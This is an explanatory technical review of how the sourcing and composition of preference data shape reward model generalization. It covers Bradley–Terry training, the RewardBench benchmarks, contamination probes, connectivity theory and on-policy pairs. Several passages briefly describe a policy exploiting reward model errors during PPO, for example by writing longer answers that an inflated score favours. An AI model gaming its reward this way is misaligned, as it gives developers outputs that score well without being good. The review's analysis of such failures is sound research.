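# How the composition and sourcing of preference data shape reward model generalization

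## What is a reward model trained on, and how is its generalization measured?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers of language models use it in post-training, the late phase in which a model that already writes fluent text learns to give the answers people want. For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing it with a known result or by running tests on code. No such check exists for a condolence letter or for how to refuse a dangerous request. For tasks like these, developers collect judges' comparisons between responses, train a reward model to predict which response the judges prefer, and use its scores in place of the judges. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although many of the judges are now language models.

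A reward model is useful only if its scores stay accurate outside the training set. In use, it has to score responses to prompts that were not in the data, responses from language models that did not exist when the data were collected, and responses from a model that is being trained to earn high scores. Here, "transfer" means reliability under these conditions. Open reward models often lack it, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from the hypothesis that this is mostly because their preference data are too narrow, labelled by AI, or poorly checked. Testing that hypothesis requires care about what the data consist of and what counts as success.

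### How a preference pair comes about

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Building these pairs into a training set involves several choices, often made by different people at different times. Prompts may come from logs of real conversations or an older dataset, or annotators or a language model may write new ones. Someone also chooses the generators, which are the models or people that write the two responses. A labeller then decides which response is better. The labeller may be a human annotator, a language model acting as judge, or a program that checks the answer. Filtering then removes or relabels doubtful pairs. Finally, the developers choose the mixture, meaning which collections go into the training set and in what proportions.

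Two widely used training sets show how much these choices can vary. The preference mixture for Tulu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), holds about 270,000 pairs. Its prompts come from many sources, a wide pool of models wrote the responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the pairs. The Chinese company Skywork AI built its set of 80,000 pairs almost entirely by filtering and mixing preference datasets that others had already published. Skywork's later collection, SynPref-40M, applies that approach on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million after curation. More than 99% of the collection contains prompts or responses written by language models, and information seeking and coding together make up over 70% of it. Despite the collection's size, role play (0.37%) and brainstorming (0.16%)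 are a very small share of what a reward model trained on it learns from.

Whether a preference pair is on-policy depends on the policy, the language model that the developer will train against the reward model's scores. Responses sampled from the policy are on-policy, and those from other models or from people are off-policy. For example, the Tulu 3 mixture includes responses from Tulu 3 SFT, the family's checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). These responses are on-policy for anyone who starts from that checkpoint, but they become less so as training changes what the policy typically produces.

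### From pairs to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, named after two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is then

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

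and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the average loss small.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model scores the chosen explanation 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability that the chosen explanation is preferred is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18, the loss would be 1.70, and the gradient on the score difference would be about four and a half times as large. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training, while a confidently wrong ranking or a wrong label has a large effect. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, because the loss depends only on the difference. A single response's score therefore has no meaning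 by itself, and what the comparisons determine about the scores depends on which responses they link.

### Three tests of transfer

The easiest test is accuracy on unseen pairs. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher; guessing gives 50%. If the unseen pairs are a held-out slice of the training data, they share its generators, labeller and kinds of prompt, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of transfer. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) gives an example. On pairs from the training distribution, an ordinary scalar reward model did better than generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge. On two outside benchmarks it came last or nearly last, with 75.7% on RM-Bench and 65.8% on PPE Correctness.

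Best-of-N sampling is closer to real use than comparing two given responses. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. This is also a harsher test, because a single bad answer with an inflated score is enough to spoil the result, and a larger N gives more chances for one to appear. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) raised N to 32 on five sets of questions with checkable answers. Accuracy kept rising with the paper's own reward models but levelled off or fell with some older ones.

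The third test is to train a policy with the reward model, usually by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. The reward model therefore influences the responses it later scores. If it overrates long answers, the policy will write longer ones, and soon most of the responses will fall outside the reward model's training data. The test is expensive and its outcome depends on much besides the reward model, so most studies of preference data measure only accuracy. An early result casts doubt on whether that is enough. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the RMB paper, which introduced a benchmark covering 49 real-world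 scenarios, found that pairwise accuracy correlated only weakly with downstream alignment quality.

### RewardBench 2 and what it predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Ai2, is the most careful published attempt to connect the three tests. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unreleased questions from real users, taken from the collection pipeline of WildChat, a corpus of conversations with ChatGPT. Most earlier benchmarks took their prompts from tests that developers also use to evaluate finished language models, so a correlation between scores on the two could simply reflect shared questions. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty such tests and found no overlap.

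In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model must give the correct response the highest score, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate in the view of two AI judges | Contain factual errors, some of them induced by instruction |
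| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Right answer, checked by hand | Wrong answers |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, fully or in part, as a rubric requires | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | Ordinary answer to the user's question | Answers to a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally valid answers | Invalid answers |

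The Ties domain has its own scoring rule. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every valid answer should score above every invalid one, and the gap between valid and invalid answers should exceed the spread among the valid ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one from the larger Focus domain. The responses come from 20 models and some human writers. Malik and colleagues wanted this variety because they had found that reward models tend to give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on.

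RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling well. RewardBench 2 tested this with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following, and the response that each reward model scored highest was selected. Average benchmark score and average downstream result had a correlation of 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests exercises those skills. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, however, and a high correlation over such a range does not mean that the benchmark can order the best few. The result is also based on candidate responses from only one policy.

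The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor policies. But among reward models that matched the training set-up, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies, which scored around 60.

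That result depends heavily on the match between the reward model and the policy's training set-up. When the reward model had started from a different branch of the model family than the policy (Meta's Llama Instruct rather than Tulu SFT), the policy did much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved it. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts also hurt, though less. Changing the strength of the drift penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a top reward model and retraining it within one's own set-up, instead of downloading the model itself.

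Part of the explanation may be that accuracy doesn't measure how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's own responses. Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin and others showing that this variation also affects how well PPO works. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give a policy's responses nearly equal scores, which leaves PPO little to learn from.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues fits the plateau. They trained the same starting policy, again Tulu 3 8B SFT, separately with three reward models that score 62.9, 65.6 and 66.5 on RewardBench 2. ArmoRM, the highest scorer, produced the weakest policy on both of their conversation tests. However, the models' average scores across all the reward-model benchmarks in the study ranked them in the same order as their policies. With only three models, this is weak evidence for testing on several benchmarks.

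In a comparison of datasets, a gain of three or four points on RewardBench 2 is decent evidence of better best-of-N selection but weak evidence of a better policy after PPO. A collapse in the score, however, is a serious warning sign.

### Why high scores on the first RewardBench meant less than they seemed to

In 2024, Nathan Lambert and colleagues released *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models. It had 2,985 pairs about chat, safety and reasoning, and it became the standard benchmark. Scores soon passed 90%. Liu and colleagues then compared the *RewardBench* scores of 31 top open reward models with the same models' average scores on seven newer benchmarks. The two were positively correlated overall, but as *RewardBench* scores went from about 80% to above 90%, results on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same.

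Two models from their results show how much rankings can differ between benchmarks. FsfairX, an older reward model, scores 84.7 on the first RewardBench, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4. On RMB, FsfairX leads by 70.2 to 53.4. It also leads on PPE Preference, which consists of real users' votes, by 63.1 to 52.3, which puts QRM barely above chance. RewardBench 2 does not reveal this weakness either, since QRM's score of 76.7 placed it second in the table that Malik and colleagues published. Fresh prompts improve a benchmark, but it is still only one sample of what people ask and prefer.

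One likely cause is that the leading reward models are so similar. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open reward models from the September 2025 leaderboard, all of which still descend from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from varying one approach that happened to suit the benchmark.

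Leaked test questions are the other obvious possible explanation for the high scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's 80,000 pairs at first included 4,957 that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, and that the company removed them in a second version. But Liu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 92.5 with the first version of the data and 93.1 with the second, so the overlap by itself does not explain the high scores. Selecting data that resemble the benchmark in style and subject can also raise a score without copying any questions, and filters for duplicates will not detect it.

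### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Recent work mostly reports five benchmarks: RewardBench 2; PPE, which has one part for human preference and one for correctness; RMB; RM-Bench, which tests whether attractive style can outweigh a factual error; and JudgeBench, which has hard questions with right answers. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still used the first RewardBench in November. Skywork-Reward-V2, from 2025, remains the strongest of the models that return only a score. Its main rivals are systems in which a large language model reasons at length about the responses. One of these, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives a judge model a written evaluation procedure and tools for checking claims.

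| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M variant | 86.5 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | – | – | – | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9 | – | – | – | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| INF-ORM 70B (2024) | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |

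The result in the first row is questionable. The "40M variant" was trained on the 26 million curated pairs plus pairs recovered from the discarded ones by swapping chosen and rejected. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025), also the first author of the HelpSteer2 preference dataset, suspected that this model had become tuned to the benchmarks. Wang noticed that 154 JudgeBench items end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, and deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which doesn't change which response is right. Four other Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The 40M variant lost 13.6 points, about 21 items, and dropped from well above the version trained without the recovered pairs to slightly below it.

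This is one probe on a small set of items, and Wang presents it as suggestive. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with benchmark prompts, and later searched for much shorter overlaps but found no real contamination. Wang could not settle whether the data was contaminated because Skywork had not yet released the 40 million pairs when he wrote. The figure in the second row is safer to compare against.

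Even the results in that row transfer less widely than they appear to. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists newer benchmarks for narrower uses, including instruction following, answers that draw on retrieved documents, images and AI agents. In IF-RewardBench, the instruction-following benchmark, a reward model ranks several responses, and its score is a rank correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. In the figures that Chen and colleagues reproduce for Skill-RM, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B averages 0.133 and Skill-RM reaches 0.524. The same Skywork model scores 66.2% in RewardBench 2's domain for precise instructions, where guessing would score 25%. Picking the one response that obeys a single added constraint turns out to be a different skill from ranking several responses to more complex instructions.

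### What DPO experiments can and cannot tell

A large share of the evidence about preference data comes from experiments without any separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to an implicit score,

implicit score = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

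where π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. In plain words, the policy learns to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with where it began. DPO is simpler and cheaper than PPO, so researchers who want to compare ten datasets often run DPO ten times and test the resulting policies.

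A DPO-trained model's implicit score can be used to rank new responses, like a reward model's score. The first RewardBench evaluated DPO-trained models this way. According to Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, three of the top five models at the benchmark's launch were language models trained with DPO.

An experiment that tests a DPO policy's answers does not measure how well the policy ranks responses. In DPO, preference pairs show which response is better and also supply the text whose probability training raises or lowers. A dataset with excellent chosen responses might improve the policy by making such text more likely, while teaching it little about how to tell good responses from bad in general. A reward model needs that general ability because best-of-N sampling and PPO use it to score responses that appear in no dataset. Standard DPO doesn't score new responses during training, so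 errors that a PPO policy would find and exploit can go unnoticed.

Reward models that differ widely in accuracy can produce policies that perform about equally well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with matched reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, and all the resulting policies performed at about the level of Tulu 3 8B DPO, which scores 60.3 on the nine tasks. That policy was trained on the same Tulu preference mixture that Malik and colleagues used for reward models. A tie between two datasets under DPO therefore does not show that they would train equally good reward models. A clear win for one dataset under DPO is a reason to try it for a reward model, but the reward model's own scores are needed to test whether the dataset transfers better.

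## What does a reward model learn from a given set of comparisons?

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gives every response a score, whatever pairs it was trained on. How well those scores reflect the judges' preferences depends on how the pairs were produced. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes this dependence by treating a preference dataset as draws from a distribution P(x, y⁺, y⁻) over prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses, without assuming that a true score underlies it.

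The preference information in such a dataset comes down to one quantity, which is how often y is the chosen response when y and y′ appear together:

ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) ).

A Bradley–Terry model can match the data exactly only if some score r satisfies ω(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) for every pair compared.

### The score as a ratio of densities

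One way of building pairs guarantees that such a score exists. Suppose a developer draws the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from another, independently of each other once the prompt is fixed. Write p₊(y | x) and p₋(y | x) for the probabilities that the two sources produce y. The probability of seeing y chosen over y′ is then proportional to p₊(y | x) · p₋(y′ | x), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to p₊(y′ | x) · p₋(y | x). Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm leaves a difference between two terms, each of which involves only one response. That is the Bradley–Terry form, with the score

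r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ),

up to a constant for each prompt.

Suppose answers to "Why is the sky blue?" differ only in whether they mention scattering. The source of chosen answers mentions it 60% of the time, and the source of rejected answers 20% of the time. An answer that mentions scattering gets a reward of log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, and one that doesn't gets log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69. The gap of 1.79 corresponds to a preference probability of 86%, which equals the share of pairs in which the answer with scattering is chosen, among pairs where only one answer mentions it.

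The score measures how much more typical a response is of the chosen source than of the rejected one. Quality does not enter the calculation, which is the same whether the feature is a correct explanation or a stock opening phrase. When the chosen responses come from a "good" generator and the rejected ones from a "bad" generator, the reward model therefore learns to tell the generators apart. This amounts to learning quality only to the extent that the generators differ in quality and in nothing else.

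Independence is sufficient for a score to exist, but it isn't necessary. In ordinary annotation, one policy writes both responses and a judge picks the better one, so the chosen and rejected responses are dependent. If there are only two responses, A and B, and A wins 80% of the time, training correctly finds a score gap of log 4, or 1.39. But A also makes up 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, while B does the opposite, so the density-ratio formula would give a gap of 2.77, twice the right value. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever a score fits, some independent pair of sources would have produced the same preference probabilities, though these are not necessarily the sources that produced the data. The formula therefore literally describes data from two separate generators, but it is only an analogy for data in which a judge compared two samples from one policy.

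### Why edited pairs are different

Some datasets contain pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other. For example, a person or a model corrects a flawed answer, and the correction becomes the chosen response. Anyone who has seen the rejected response can then nearly predict the chosen one, so the probability of the pair no longer factors into one term for each response. Pukdee and colleagues give this as an example of a strong violation of independence and a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data.

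If the edited version always wins, the preference probability is 1, which no finite gap between scores can produce. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until something else, such as regularization or the end of the run, stops it. The size of the gap then has little to do with how much the edit improved the answer. Each draft is also compared only with its own correction, so the comparisons don't establish which of two corrected answers to the same prompt is better.

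The ranking within each pair can still be correct. Because the two responses differ almost only in the edit, the pair may even isolate the edit's effect quite well. But the developer no longer has a guarantee that scores are comparable across pairs.

### When no single score fits

Giving each response a single score often cannot reproduce judges' preferences exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that such scores fit if and only if the log odds (the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, if A beats B with log odds of 1, and B beats C with log odds of 1, then A has to beat C with log odds of 2, which is an 88% win rate. If A beats C at any other rate, no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

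Real data break it for several reasons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example in which three people each rank three responses consistently, yet two of the three prefer the first to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Mixed instructions can have a similar effect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared responses for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in the other. A reward model trained on both parts is not given the standard that applied to each comparison.

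Training still produces an answer in such cases, and Pukdee and colleagues show which one. The expected loss equals

constant + Z · average over compared pairs of KL( ω(y beats y′ | x) ‖ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's preference probability is from the one in the data, and Z is a positive constant. The average runs over pairs in proportion to how often they occur in the training set. So the model converges on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, and a pair that annotators compared a thousand times pulls on the scores a hundred times as hard as one they compared ten times.

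More data of the same kind will not remove the error caused by preferences that a single score cannot represent. Pukdee and colleagues started with synthetic preferences that a known score fitted perfectly, then added cyclic ones (A over B, B over C, C over A) in a way that kept the same score as the closest approximation. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached that score with or without the cycles. The average error in predicted preference probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points without the cycles, but only to 6.6 points with them.

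The closest approximation can put responses in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, in descending order of true quality. Suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, because its advantages over them take effort to see, and B beats C 88% of the time, because C has a flaw that is easy to spot. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank B above A.

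Average win rates explain why. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fitted score ranks responses by this average, which voting theorists call the Borda count. B ranks above A because it wins so often against C, a weak response.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Xing tested whether one score per language model could account for 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, and Xing could reject every possible set of scores (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and part of that was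 noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. The analysis also pooled all prompts and visitors into one score per language model, whereas a reward model has to score individual responses, where disagreement could be larger.

### Why the reward depends on the policy that wrote the responses

If comparison frequency affects the fitted scores, then so does the policy that generated the responses, because in RLHF that policy usually determines the frequency. Munos and colleagues consider the case in which a developer samples both responses from one policy π. They argue that because a reward model scores one response at a time, each score implicitly compares that response with the others π tends to generate. They prove that the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate against π, whether or not it predicts any individual pair correctly.

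Suppose the policy writes the three responses above, A, B and C, equally often. All pairs are then equally common, and B has the highest fitted score, as before. Now suppose the policy writes A and B two fifths of the time each and C one fifth of the time. Comparisons between A and B become twice as common as either of the other two kinds. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B's win rate falls to 56%, and A's fitted score is now higher than B's. The ranking changes because the policy writes fewer bad answers, which is the aim of training, even though the judges' preferences within each pair stay the same.

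For this reason, Munos and colleagues argue that developers who alternate between training a policy and collecting new comparisons have to relearn the reward model each time. They propose replacing it with a pairwise preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the correct output for a pair is the share of people who prefer one response to the other, regardless of how the developer chose the pair. They acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect model, the predictions will still depend somewhat on which comparisons were collected, because they are better where comparisons are plentiful.

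An ordinary reward model can also be independent of the policy that produced the responses, under conditions that are hard to meet. If Bradley–Terry scores describe the preferences exactly, the reward model can represent those scores, and the data are unlimited, then every policy that produces the same range of responses leads to the same preference probabilities. How often each response appears doesn't matter, because the model can fit every pair without making its fit to another pair worse. Munos and colleagues prove that if Bradley–Terry scores cannot describe the preferences, then for any policy there is another that can produce the same responses but leads to a different reward.

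How the developer pairs the responses can matter as well as how often each one appears. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility a policy loses when its developer fits one Bradley–Terry reward to users who disagree. They measure this loss as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained policy delivers. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with β, a parameter for how sharply users' choices follow their utilities. The ratio has no upper bound if the developer draws the two responses in a correlated way instead of independently. These theorems are about policies and the worst possible population of users, so they don't measure the loss from a typical dataset. They are still a second reason for caution with edited pairs, since editing makes the two responses strongly correlated.

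### Margin and connectivity

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited data. With a finite training set, a reward model can rank pairs badly even when a perfect scoring function exists. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to two properties, margin and connectivity.

The margin of a pair is the difference in true score between its two responses,

Δ*(x; y, y′) = r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′),

where r* is the score that the developer wants the model to learn. A reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the difference itself. If the true margin is 2, an error of 1.5 is harmless. If the true margin is 1, the same error can reverse the order.

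Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons limit those errors on the responses that the model will meet at test time. Let H be the set of reward models that the training could produce, for example all settings of a network's weights. Connectivity is

λ = the smallest value, over all f and g in H, of ( average over training pairs of (Δf − Δg)² ) / ( variance of f − g over test responses ),

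where Δf is the score difference that f assigns to a pair, and the variance is taken within each prompt and then averaged. In words, take two candidate reward models that disagree about the test responses, and ask how much they disagree about the training pairs. If any two candidates agree on every training pair but disagree at test time, the data cannot tell them apart, and connectivity is zero.

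The accuracy bound combines the two properties. Assuming that the true score is in H and that the data follow it, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

accuracy ≥ max over k > 0 of [ Pr( |Δ*| ≥ k ) − D · Comp(H, δ) / (k² · λ) ].

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least k. The second bounds the share of pairs on which the model's error reaches k. D is a constant, and Comp grows with the flexibility of the model class and shrinks with more comparisons. A larger k shrinks the second term but also the first, so the bound uses whichever k gives the best result. Wide margins and high connectivity raise the guaranteed accuracy.

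This is a worst-case guarantee with an unspecified constant, so nobody can use it to predict that a dataset will give, say, 80% accuracy. When connectivity is close to zero, the bound guarantees nothing, though the model may still do well by luck or because its features suit the task. Pukdee and colleagues' synthetic experiments, with 16 items and small neural networks, gave results consistent with the bound. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, improved accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. When the researchers varied the rejected responses from very easy to very hard, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

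### Four responses and two comparisons

The smallest case of zero connectivity has four responses to one prompt. Suppose annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, and that A and C each win 80% of the time. Training determines only that A should score 1.39 above B and that C should score 1.39 above D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Second solution | 11.39 | 10 | 1.39 | 0 |
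| Third solution | 1.39 | 0 | 11.39 | 10 |

All three solutions have the same training loss. In the second, even the loser B scores far above C, and in the third, D scores far above A. The comparisons contain no information about whether A is better than C, and another million of the same two kinds would add none.

When each response has its own free score, connectivity can be computed from a graph whose points are the responses and whose lines are the comparisons. It equals the number of responses multiplied by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair is compared. That eigenvalue is zero whenever the graph has separate pieces. Comparing B with C as well would join the pieces here. With comparisons divided equally among the three pairs, connectivity rises from 0 to 0.78. With the same number divided equally among all six possible pairs,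 it reaches 2.67.

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so training on A and B also changes the scores of C and D. If A and C both cite sources and B and D do not, the model may well score A and C about equally, and that may be right. But no judge compared A with C, so that result comes from the network's features and how it generalizes. Connectivity therefore depends on the model class. A more flexible class contains more models that agree on the training pairs but disagree elsewhere, so its connectivity for the same data is the same or lower.

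### A test on four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University; SHP, which derives preferences from votes on Reddit comments; and UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset with AI labels. They trained a reward model on each dataset, using a linear layer over frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, relabelled by Skywork-Reward-V2 8B.

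| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues interpret the results as support for the theory. The two datasets that strongly emphasize safety have wide margins but poor connectivity to general-purpose test pairs, and they do worst. SHP has the best connectivity but the narrowest margins. UltraFeedback does well on both measures and has the highest accuracy.

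Some of the details fit less well. HH-RLHF has a higher margin and connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, though the accuracy difference is within the noise. The table reports the margins assigned by the trained models, while the theorem uses the margin of the true score on the test pairs, which is the same for all four models because they share a test set. Connectivity, as defined for this experiment, equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's own training pairs score 0.0009, below SHP's. Sampling error may be part of the reason, since for a linear model the measure depends on the worst direction in an embedding space with thousands of dimensions. Whatever the cause, figures this far from their expected value are a rough diagnostic at best.

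The design also limits what the accuracies can show. The test is in-distribution for UltraFeedback, so its lead doesn't make it a better training set in general, and a test on pairs from HH-RLHF might reverse the order. The test labels come from another reward model, so "accuracy" means agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2, including any mistakes and stylistic preferences it has. The four datasets differ in prompts, generators, labellers and label noise at once, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It measured reward models directly, but only by pairwise accuracy, and it never fine-tuned the underlying language model.

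The gap between SHP and the two safety-focused datasets is the most informative result, because none of the three comes from the same source as the test data. SHP scores about four points higher than the other two despite having the narrowest learned margins. We would expect this if coverage of the test distribution matters, but testing that properly would require human-labeled held-out pairs from all four sources.

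## Should the compared responses come from the model that will be trained?

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only what the policy writes. This is the basic argument for on-policy pairs, in which both responses are samples from the policy. Suppose a small model often answers medical questions with the right diagnosis but the wrong dose. Its reward model has to score wrong doses lower. Comparisons between two answers from a much stronger model, both with the right dose, would teach it something about completeness or tone, but not how to score a wrong dose. On-policy pairs also matter when no single score fits the judges' preferences, because the learned scores then depend on which policy wrote the responses.

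The argument against on-policy pairs is that a weak policy rarely writes an excellent response. If one response in a thousand is excellent, 5,000 on-policy pairs will contain about ten excellent responses, and only about one pair in a million will contain two. Yet training is supposed to make excellent responses common, and *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring errors among the best responses do the most damage. A stronger model can supply excellent responses on demand.

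Outside responses are also cheaper to use. Each new policy needs its own on-policy pairs with new labels, and those pairs go out of date as the policy changes. Public datasets are off-policy for nearly everyone who downloads them. If they worked as well as on-policy pairs, developers could label a pair once and use it for many models.

### A direct test with reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of pair and a third on both, then used them for reinforcement learning. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and the subject was health. For each of 5,000 medical prompts, they sampled two responses from the policy or two from Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled the better one. The reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

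The policy was then trained against each reward model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the fully post-trained version of the same model. The policy was also tested on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by experts.

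| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy (Qwen3-8B-Base) | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Off-policy (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

On-policy pairs did better than off-policy pairs on both tests. Adding the Gemini pairs to the on-policy ones raised the win rate by 3.9 points but did not change the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model superficial features that an AI judge scores highly, without improving the medical content.

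The differences are small. Before reinforcement learning, the policy had a win rate of 10.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.1721, so even the worst of the three reward models produced most of the available gain. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error on a difference between two win rates is about two points, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. The 4.4-point gap between on-policy and off-policy pairs is probably real, but far from certain.

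The higher win rate with both sets is harder to interpret. The combined set was twice as large, so its reward model trained on twice as many of GPT-4.1's judgements, and GPT-4.1 also judged the result. The reward model may just have learned GPT-4.1's preferences better. Ten passes over 5,000 pairs could also cause overfitting, which more data of any kind would reduce. A fairer comparison would have included a reward model trained on 10,000 on-policy pairs.

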